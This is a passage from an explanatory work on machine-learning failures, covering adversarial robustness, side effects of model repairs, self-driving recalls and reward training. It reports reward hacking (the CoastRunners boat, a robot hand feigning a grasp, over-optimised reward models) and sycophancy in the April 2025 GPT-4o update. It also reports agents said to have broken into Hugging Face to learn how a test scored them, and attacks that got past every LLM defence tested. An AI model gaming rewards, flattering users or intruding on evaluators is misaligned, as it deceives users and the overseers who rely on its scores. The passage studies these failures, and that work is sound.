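Randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed into a widely used method in 2019, can guarantee an answer without relying on any particular attack. The classifier examines many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and gives the answer that comes up most often. The guarantee is that no change to the picture smaller than R can alter that answer:

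R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value. pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, or a safe lower estimate of it, and pB is a safe upper estimate for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. R measures the size of the whole change, as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

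With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1:

R = 0.25 × (1.2816 + 1.2816) ≈ 0.64

The formula works because a small change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap. After a change of size d, the probability of the leading answer is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), and the runner-up's is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). R is the value of d at which these two limits are equal. In the example, both limits equal 0.5 at that point. The argument does not depend on the network's inner workings or the attacker's skill.

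The developers estimate pA by sampling, so the guarantee has a small, stated chance of being wrong. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, then by the 3/n rule pA is at least 0.997 with 95 per cent confidence. With σ = 0.5 and pB taken as 0.003, R is about 1.4. A hundred times as many copies would raise R only to about 2.0. The rule is valid here because the developers generate the noise themselves and know that the trials are independent.

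The certificate leaves out a great deal:

- It says that the answer will not change, but the answer may be wrong to begin with.
- It covers only the classifier that votes over noisy copies, and a single run of the same network has no such protection.
- A slight rotation or a patch of glare can easily exceed R, even if a person would still recognise the picture at once.
- The protected change may be tiny when spread over a whole picture. An R of 0.64 over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture allows each to move by about 0.012, or 3 steps on the usual scale of 255. For a picture with 150,528 values, a common size for larger classifiers, it allows less than half a step.

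More noise increases R only if the network can still recognise the pictures, and heavy noise usually reduces accuracy. Even so, randomized smoothing is a theory in the sense used earlier, because it applies to inputs that nobody has tried and gives a limit. Like the theory of flutter, it came years after the failure it addressed.

### Useful but fragile features

Randomized smoothing does not explain why adversarial examples exist. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that they come from real patterns in the training data. Some patterns help to predict the label, but a small change to the picture can remove or reverse them. Unlike the snow behind the bears, they are not visible to people. Training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, so it can learn to rely on these patterns.

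"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) tested whether adversarial alterations contain information that helps a network classify ordinary pictures. The paper built a training set by altering each picture slightly so that an existing network would misclassify it, then using the wrong answer as its label. A picture that still looked like a dog might carry the label "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. If the alterations had been meaningless, the network should have learned nothing useful about real cats from them.

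If this explanation is right, adversarial examples should carry over between networks trained on different pictures of the same things, because those networks will pick up similar patterns. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen this. Removing the fragile patterns from the training data should make a network more robust even with ordinary training, and Ilyas and colleagues found that it did. Adversarial training should also reduce accuracy somewhat on unaltered pictures, because it stops the network from using patterns that help classify them.

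The explanation by Ilyas and colleagues predicts some general behaviour, but not which patterns a network will use or how robust it will be, so each classifier still has to be tested. Preetum Nakkiran also constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learned nothing useful, which shows that fragile features do not account for every case. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) found no consensus on the cause.

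### Robust accuracy by 2026

Researchers now commonly compare defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) used 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard that were published between 2018 and 2024. The table shows how accuracy improved against an attacker who could change each pixel value by up to about 8/255. The first figure comes from the tests by Athalye and colleagues, the second from RobustBench, and the others from CodeSOTA's *robustbench-cifar10-linf*, a page of collected scores.

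| Year of model | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 47% |
| 2019 | 59.5% |
| 2021 | 66.1% |
| 2023 | 71.1% |

This is progress, though it is slowing. In 2018 an ordinary network could already classify about 95 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74 per cent on altered pictures. They also studied how robustness grew with larger networks and more data, and predicted that it would level off near 90 per cent. Human accuracy on the altered pictures seemed to level off there too, because some of the permitted changes made a picture look like something else. Part of the remaining gap therefore comes from how researchers define the problem.

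Classifiers for larger and more varied pictures do worse. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that eleven robust ImageNet classifiers scored between 69.6 and 79.1 per cent on unaltered pictures and between 38.8 and 53.6 per cent under AutoAttack, with a limit of only 4/255. The test used 1,000 pictures, so each figure could be off by about 3 percentage points.

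Increasing model size improved robustness, but not very efficiently. Within one family of 2022 models, robust accuracy rose from 43.1 to 49.6 per cent as the number of parameters grew from 26 million to 104 million. A 2023 model of a different design matched the largest of them with only 23 million. On this limited evidence, a better design or training method improved robustness as much as a roughly fourfold increase in size.

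### Why the problem may be getting harder

Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that after a decade of work, researchers have not solved even the simple problem of defending against small changes to pictures, and that language models make the task harder. Two of their co-authors, Carlini and Tramèr, had helped break many of the earlier defences.

With images, researchers can agree on a limit to how much an attack may change each pixel, such as 8/255, and count the wrong answers. No comparable limit exists for text, because any input might produce a harmful answer, and people may disagree about which answers are harmful. Automated searches found the strongest attacks on image classifiers, but Rando and colleagues report that human experts still do better against language models. When an automated attack on a language model fails, it is therefore weaker evidence that the model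 is safe than it would be for an image classifier. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test on the same system.

In October 2025 Carlini, Tramèr and others reported getting past all twelve published language-model defences they tested, most with a success rate above 90 per cent.

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections. Progress may look slower partly because researchers have moved from an artificial problem to the real one. Newer models also seem harder to attack, and several layers of protection may reduce harm enough in practice. Rando and colleagues accept that typical attacks may now succeed less often, but they see hardly any improvement against the strongest ones. They also worry that outsiders will find it difficult to test complicated, secret protections.

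They think demonstrating attacks on real systems is still worthwhile when the possible harm is clear. For scientific work, they recommend narrower problems with exact definitions, such as the limit on pixel changes, so that researchers can at least tell whether a new defence is better than the last.

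## Why repairing a learned system can break it elsewhere, 2015 to 2026

Developers who find a mistake in a learned system often add examples of it to the training data and train the system further. This may remove the mistake, but it also changes parameters the system uses for other inputs, and the system may then handle some of those inputs wrongly. Researchers have measured this effect in image classifiers and language models. Driverless-car companies have had similar trouble on public roads, though many of their faults arose where learned parts interacted with hand-written rules.

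### Why a repair spreads

The classifier that relies on snow to tell bears from dogs might add 2 to a picture's score for snow, subtract 1 for a narrow muzzle and 1.5 for a white coat, and answer "bear" if the total is above zero. A dark dog with a narrow muzzle, standing in snow, would then score 2 − 1 = 1, so the classifier would call it a bear.

The developers want the dog to score −1. The smallest change that achieves this is to subtract 1 from each of the two weights involved, so that snow counts for 1 and a narrow muzzle for −2. This corrects the dog's score, but it also lowers the score of a polar bear with a broad muzzle from 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the classifier now gets the polar bear wrong.

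A neural network behaves in roughly the same way when one small training step corrects its score on an input a. The score on another input b also moves:

change at b ≈ (change at a) × (gₐ·g_b)/(gₐ·gₐ)

Here gₐ lists how strongly the score for a responds to each parameter, g_b does the same for b, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The polar bear shares one of the dog's two features, so the ratio is 1/2 and the polar bear's score moves half as far as the dog's. A repair stays local only if the ratio is close to zero for every input the developers want to leave alone, and they can calculate it only for pictures they have.

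D. Sculley and colleagues at Google wrote in 2015 that in machine learning systems, "changing anything changes everything". They applied this to a model's inputs, its training settings and the choice of data. They also warned about training a second model to correct the errors of a first. If another team later improves the first model, the second will keep correcting errors that no longer occur, and the combined result may get worse.

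In an extreme case, known as catastrophic forgetting, a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums involving the number one, and then only on sums involving two. It soon got the first set wrong. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training. Another method, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for the old task:

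L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2)·Σᵢ Fᵢ·(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the loss on the new task, θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after the old training, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old answers depend on that parameter. A larger λ protects the old skill better but makes the new task harder to learn. Either method protects only what the developers' old examples cover.

### Models with equal scores

Developers can instead train a new model from scratch on the corrected data, but it may differ from the old one in ways they did not intend. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed how large these differences can be in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training method underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

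In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, changing only the random numbers that training started from. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the copies were all about 76 per cent accurate, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 percentage points. On coarsely pixelated pictures, average accuracy fell to about 20 per cent and the standard deviation rose to more than 2 percentage points. Developers could not have used the ordinary test to predict which copies would handle pixelation better.

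D'Amour and colleagues also illustrated the problem with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows in proportion to e^((β−γ)t), where β is the number of people each case infects per day and γ is the share of cases that recover per day. Early data therefore reveal β − γ but not the two numbers separately. The share of the population infected at the peak depends on their ratio, R = β/γ:

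peak = 1 − (1 + ln R)/R

For example, β = 0.3 with γ = 0.2 gives the same early growth as β = 0.15 with γ = 0.05, so both fit the early data equally well. But R is 1.5 in the first case and 3 in the second, so the peaks are about 6 and 30 per cent of the population. Somebody planning hospital beds would need to know which was right.

### Counting what an update breaks

A case that the old version of a model handled correctly and the new version gets wrong is called a negative flip. Sijie Yan and colleagues defined its rate in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020):

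NFR = (number of cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) / N

N is the total number of test cases. Suppose an update reduces a model's error rate from 10 to 9 per cent on 10,000 cases:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 8,700 | 300 |
| Old model wrong | 400 | 600 |

The update fixed 400 cases and broke 300, so the negative flip rate is 3 per cent. A third of the new model's 900 errors are on cases the old model got right. The overall score shows only the net gain of 100. If the two models' errors had been independent, the update would have broken about 810 cases and fixed about 910, and the score would have improved by the same amount.

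Negative flips matter most to people who have adapted to the old model. A doctor may know which kinds of scan a program misreads and check those by hand. After an update, the program makes fewer mistakes in total, but the doctor no longer knows which scans to check.

Yan and colleagues reduced negative flips by training the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the examples that the old one got right. This is useful but covers only examples that the developers have. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) reports that an updated model may also misclassify an adversarial example that the old one classified correctly, even if the new model is at least as accurate on ordinary pictures.

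Flips are harder to count in language models, because a test of one narrow skill can mislead. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, released three months apart, whether each of 500 numbers was prime. All 500 were. The older version answered 97.6 per cent correctly and the newer one 2.4 per cent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried numbers that were not prime and found that the older version still nearly always answered "prime" and the newer one "not prime", so neither could do the task reliably. The update had changed the model's usual guess, which made it worse on primes and better on other numbers.

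Training on a narrow task can also change a language model's general behavior. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. When they asked it selected questions unrelated to programming, about a fifth of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, while the original model gave almost no such answers. They chose the questions to bring out the effect, so a fifth is not an estimate for everyday use. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. The researchers were not trying to repair the model, but a developer who had tested it only on programming would have missed the change.

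### A repair that nobody runs

Even a correct repair helps only if it replaces the faulty version. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when language models repeatedly edit programs that control permissions. The models tried to make the programs more efficient to run, while the models' own parameters stayed fixed. The experiments therefore concern the choice between versions and don't directly test retraining.

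In one example, a program checked a user's permission once, stored the result, and checked again only when the user's digital pass changed. It did less work than the original program, which made a full check every time, and it passed every initial test. The researchers then added delegated permission, which someone higher up could withdraw without changing the pass. After a withdrawal, the new program kept using its stored result, while the original remained correct.

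Zhang and colleagues kept an archive of earlier programs and their test scores in each of 48 editing histories. In 22 of them, a system that chose programs by their old scores continued to select an unsafe one, although the archive contained a correct alternative. Rerunning the tests under the new conditions removed all 22 failures, but independently composed tests still found unauthorised actions in 3 of the 48 histories.

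A program can also stay in use after it fails an up-to-date test. The researchers gave two editing models 42 faulty programs each and asked for two replacements per program. Both replacements failed in 6 cases for one editor and 8 for the other. In those cases, a rule that kept the current program when nothing better was available always left the unsafe program running, while a rule that restored the original program always made the system safe. If conditions have changed so much that no earlier version is safe, the remaining option is to pause the system.

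### Tempe, 2018, and San Francisco, 2023

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The investigators reconstructed how the car's software had labelled her:

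| Seconds before impact | Label |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle |
| 5.2 | Other |
| 4.2 | Vehicle |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other |
| 2.6 | Bicycle |
| 1.5 | Other |
| 1.2 | Bicycle |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian, according to the NTSB findings quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News. Its labels probably came from a learned component, but rules written by Uber's engineers made the errors much more dangerous. Each time the label changed, the software ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it didn't take into account that she had been moving steadily across the road. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but another rule then held back hard braking for a second, which Uber intended as a way to avoid braking for false alarms. Fortune (2019) reported that the design also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The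 safety driver was looking down instead of at the road.

Engineers in 2018 knew that people cross roads in the wrong place and that classifiers make mistakes, so the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg was largely a failure of care. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact. That is a good test of whether the revision fixed the failure in this crash, but it cannot show what else the revision changed.

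The Cruise accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 also involved both a misjudgement by the software and a rule that was wrong for the situation. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but struck her too. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had mistaken the crash for a side collision and followed a rule to move out of traffic after such collisions, which is sensible when nobody is under the car. California then suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and in November Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would remain stopped after a similar crash.

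### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing red lights or has extended its stop sign. In autumn 2025, driverless taxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to an update that was not directly related to school buses.

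The software already had a feature that kept the cars from blocking certain vehicles, including school buses, and this feature had caused no known trouble of this kind. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, then changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was blocking the bus, and the old feature moved the car out of the way. Sculley and colleagues had described much the same hazard ten years earlier, in which improving one component disrupts another that relies on its output.

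Waymo noticed the first known case on 22 September through its own monitoring. Its engineers found the cause in October and installed a correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Meanwhile, police or school authorities issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault. On 10 December, the company filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles and reported no collisions.

But cars continued to pass school buses. In a 20 November memo, the Austin school district in Texas told Waymo of five violations since the company's 5 November letter, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of these may have involved cars still waiting for the correction. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school travel hours until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, but Waymo refused. Austin had counted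 at least 19 violations by the time of the recall, and School Transportation News reported 24 by mid-January.

The best-documented later case had a different cause, so correcting the old feature could not have prevented it. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. The preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) record that five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

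In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened a review of Waymo's repair, covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has further improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March.

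The review does not establish that the repair failed. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo's cars ran the faulty release widely for only about two months before the repair, but the agency's earlier inquiry stayed open for almost a year afterwards. Most incidents could therefore have happened after the repair even if it made them less frequent. But Waymo had not ended the unsafe behaviour when it declared the repair complete, and outsiders cannot yet tell how many of the later incidents came from the original fault, a side effect of the repair or a remote assistant's error.

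### Recognising a hazard and responding to it

Waymo's other recall reports also show why it is hard to separate learned faults from faults in written rules:

| Recall filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Fault, in Waymo's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit gates and chains across the road | In detecting the barrier or in responding to it |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Drove into flood water on faster roads | The software detected the water but only slowed the car |
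| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Failure to recognise the zone, too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both |

A failure to recognise something usually suggests a fault in a learned component. Giving a hazard the wrong priority may be the error of a written rule or of a planner trained on driving examples, and the recall reports do not state which parts are learned. The difference matters for repair because an engineer can read a written rule, change one condition and list the code that uses it, while retraining a recognition component may change its output for every scene. Changing a written rule can also affect behaviour elsewhere if the rule's inputs come from a learned component, as in the school-bus case.

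Zhang and colleagues' results support how Waymo handled the flood problem. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. The same day, before it had a software repair, the company restricted where and when its cars could drive if floods were likely, as its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes. But in May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were still entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

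The construction-zone repairs have been less successful. In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs six times. The company restricted freeway driving, made changes and lifted the restrictions. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that the company stopped freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the cars when they might be in one.

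In November, three Waymo cars entered another closed section of freeway near San Francisco. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo then halted freeway driving nationwide and filed a further recall for closed lanes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on the remedy on 20 November. These repairs look like patches. They may have prevented many similar errors, but Waymo could not use them to predict where its cars would next enter a closed lane.

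### What an update does to the mileage

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers had recently been causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same 3/n rule that applies to software tests without failures, the cars would need this many miles without a death:

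n ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. According to NHTSA, Waymo had passed 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. At that pace, driving 275 million miles would take about two years and eight months.

The calculation assumes that the cars behave the same way throughout. If an update changes their behaviour, the miles driven before it are only partly evidence about the updated cars. Cars running the faulty school-bus release drove perhaps 14 million miles between its wide deployment in mid-September and the start of the correction in November. On its own, that distance without a death would show only that the death rate was below about 21 per 100 million miles, nearly twenty times the human rate.

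Most updates leave most driving unchanged, so engineers need not discard all the miles driven before an update. Suppose they could establish that an update affects only one mile in a hundred. A new fault that caused a death every million affected miles would still add one death per 100 million miles overall, almost doubling the human rate. Ruling out such a fault at 95 per cent confidence would take three million affected miles without a death, or 300 million miles of ordinary driving. Simulation or a test track could supply the affected miles much faster, provided the engineers had correctly identified the situations that the update affected. In the school-bus case, they would have had to guess that a change to prediction would affect how the car behaved around stopped buses.

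Aircraft makers avoid much of this difficulty by changing their designs slowly. Waymo can't easily do the same while it is still correcting known faults, and postponing a repair would also put people at risk.

### The advantages of a fleet

Waymo has better information about its failures than most engineers in the earlier cases had. Its cars record what their sensors detect, and the company found the first school-bus error before anyone issued a citation. Engineers can replay recorded incidents in simulation to check a new version against old mistakes, which should catch many negative flips. A replay is less reliable when the new version drives differently, because engineers then have to model how other people would have reacted.

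Simulation can also help to judge whether an accident was avoidable. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Federal investigators are examining whether the car should have been going more slowly near a school before it braked.

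Waymo's overall safety record is good, by its own figures. In December 2025 it claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). By late 2026 it was claiming 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises Safety Concerns*. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the company's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as it added cars.

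Injury crashes are common enough to allow a meaningful comparison between self-driving cars and human drivers, but deaths are much rarer. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one in three chance of going 100 million miles without a death. Averages are also a poor guide to rare situations. A car that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so the error barely affects the injury figures, even though it could injure a child stepping into the road.

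Waymo could correct more than 3,000 cars in 12 days because they all run nearly the same software. An airline would need far longer to strengthen a part on that many aircraft. But the shared software also spreads a new fault as quickly as a repair. One human driver misreading a line of cones has little effect on what the next driver does, whereas seven Waymo cars made that mistake on the same day in May.

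## Failures of training by reward and human preference, 2016 to 2026

Waymo's engineers could state what a car should do at a stopped school bus because traffic law specifies it. Developers of game-playing programs and chatbots often have no such rule, so they train the system with a reward that stands in for what they want. The system may then earn the reward in a way its designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Since 2016, developers have fixed many cases one at a time. Researchers have also measured one form of reward hacking well enough to predict it, and found that training a model to do one narrow task badly can change its behavior on other tasks.

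### The boat that went in circles

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program the company trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players try to finish the race, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for progress. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race.

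Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average the program scored 20 per cent more than human players. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the course has 40 targets worth 10 points each. A boat that hits them all and finishes the race earns 400 points and can earn no more. A boat that circles the lagoon earns 30 points per circle and passes 400 on its fourteenth circle.

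A theorem could have warned the researchers. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that designers can add intermediate rewards without changing the best strategy if each extra reward has this form:

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ(s) is a number assigned to each situation s, such as the distance covered along the course, and s′ is the next situation. The program discounts later rewards by a factor γ, which is at most 1. When γ is 1, the extra rewards around any closed loop add up to zero, so circling earns nothing. Google DeepMind (2020) used the CoastRunners boat to illustrate what can happen when intermediate rewards lack this form.

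Rewarding distance along the course would probably have fixed the boat's behavior, but the next game might award points for something else and have a different loophole. The theorem is more general, but it protects a final goal only if somebody has already written that goal down correctly. That can be done for finishing a race, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer to a medical question.

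*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises a 2022 proof that, apart from trivial cases, a stand-in reward is safe from hacking only if it ranks all policies (rules a system could use to choose what to do) in the same order as the true goal. Designers who could guarantee the same ranking would have little need for a stand-in.

In 2016 OpenAI suggested several ways around the problem, including letting people judge the program's performance. It also warned that a neural network that learned the reward might give high rewards to behaviour that served no sensible goal, much as classifiers misjudge adversarial examples. Developers later trained networks on human judgements, and this second problem appeared.

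### How developers train on human preferences

Developers start with a pre-trained language model and usually fine-tune it on good answers people have written. The model then produces two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. People generally find this easier than scoring each answer.

After collecting many such comparisons, the developers train a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a score r. They commonly assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is:

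P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reward model gives two options equal scores, the predicted chance that a person will prefer either one is one half. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scored option's chance to about 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

The developers then use the reward model to improve the language model's answers. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the developers keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

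Nobody checks most of the answers a language model gives during this training, so the model can learn to exploit any mistake in the reward model. For example, people comparing answers may prefer longer ones because they contain more information. The reward model may then learn to reward length itself, and the language model will pad its answers.

### A law for too much optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how quickly optimising a language model against a reward model goes wrong. The three OpenAI researchers needed far more comparisons than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised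 a language model against each of the smaller models. The large model's score, which they treated as the truth, rose at first and then fell with more optimisation.

They measured how far optimisation had changed the language model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y)/π₀(y) )

π₀(y) is the chance that the original model gives answer y, and π(y) is the chance after optimisation. If the new model used only an eighth of the original's answers, in the same proportions as before, the KL divergence would be ln 8, or about 2.1. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues defined d as the square root of the KL divergence and found that the true score R, counted from the starting model, followed two simple curves:

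Best of n: R = d(α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·ln d)

α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. α describes how fast the answers improve, and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls the score back down.

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β), and R falls back to zero at twice that distance. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers, and R is 1.25. Choosing from 60,000 answers would reduce R to about 1.16, and choosing from about 200 billion would reduce it to zero.

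The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that value. Reinforcement learning can move a model far from the original because each step starts from the result of the last.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers. They then ran an experiment with up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the result well. The coefficient β also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so they could estimate the peak for other sizes.

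They offered a partial explanation too. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality X plus independent random noise Z, both following bell curves. Then an answer's expected true quality above average is its score above average multiplied by:

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If true quality and the reward model's error have equal variance, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better than average. This error reduces the gain from optimisation, but more optimisation would never make the answers worse. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed most of the decline in quality to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where signs of quality such as length stop being reliable.

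The law also gives an estimate for one remedy. Developers can stop partway, collect fresh comparisons, train a new reward model and continue. If they divide the distance d into k equal rounds and the constants stay the same, adding the k short curves together gives:

R = d(α − β·ln d + β·ln k)

The gain over a single round is β·d·ln k. Gao and colleagues had not tested whether the constants would stay the same, and expected the formula to fail for very short rounds.

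In 2026 Aouad and colleagues derived the rising part of the curve from a model of choosing among random answers with limited information. They proved that the expected gain is at most:

σ · √( 2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)} )

K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread in true quality and p the share of possible answers relevant to a given question. While K is the smaller of the two terms, the limit rises in proportion to √K, which is d. Once K exceeds the other term, further optimisation cannot raise the limit. Adding comparisons raises it only slowly. If 2pM is 10,000, it would have to grow to about 10¹⁶ to double the limit. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons fitted this pattern closely. However, the proof does not establish the rate of the decline that follows too much optimisation.

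*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted results from methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, though a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well.

These results come close to a theory of over-optimisation. Developers who have fitted the constants can estimate roughly when to stop optimising, which they could not do from the boat example. But the curve describes only an average score, so it does not show which bad habit a model will develop or how much harm that habit will do. The constants may also differ in a new setting.

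Gao and colleagues named two dangers that their experiments left out. One is that people's choices may not reflect what they want. In an earlier experiment, a robotic hand trained on human feedback had learned to look as though it was grasping a ball. The other is that a capable model might manipulate whatever scores it, though they thought their models were too weak to do this. OpenAI's agents may have come closer to it in July 2026, when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to learn how a test was scoring them.

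### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic, a problem caused by the gap between what people choose and what is good for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

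The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

A simple sum shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.8 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20 per cent of the total reward, the honest answer wins by 0.88 to 0.82. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.84 to 0.76. (The numbers are invented.)

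OpenAI had tested the combined update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy, which no release test measured. OpenAI gave the favourable figures more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

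The trial with users was a poor check for this fault. If people rate flattery highly, they will tend to approve of a flattering model in a trial for the same reason they rewarded it in training. The reward and the test could therefore fail together, like backup parts that share a weakness.

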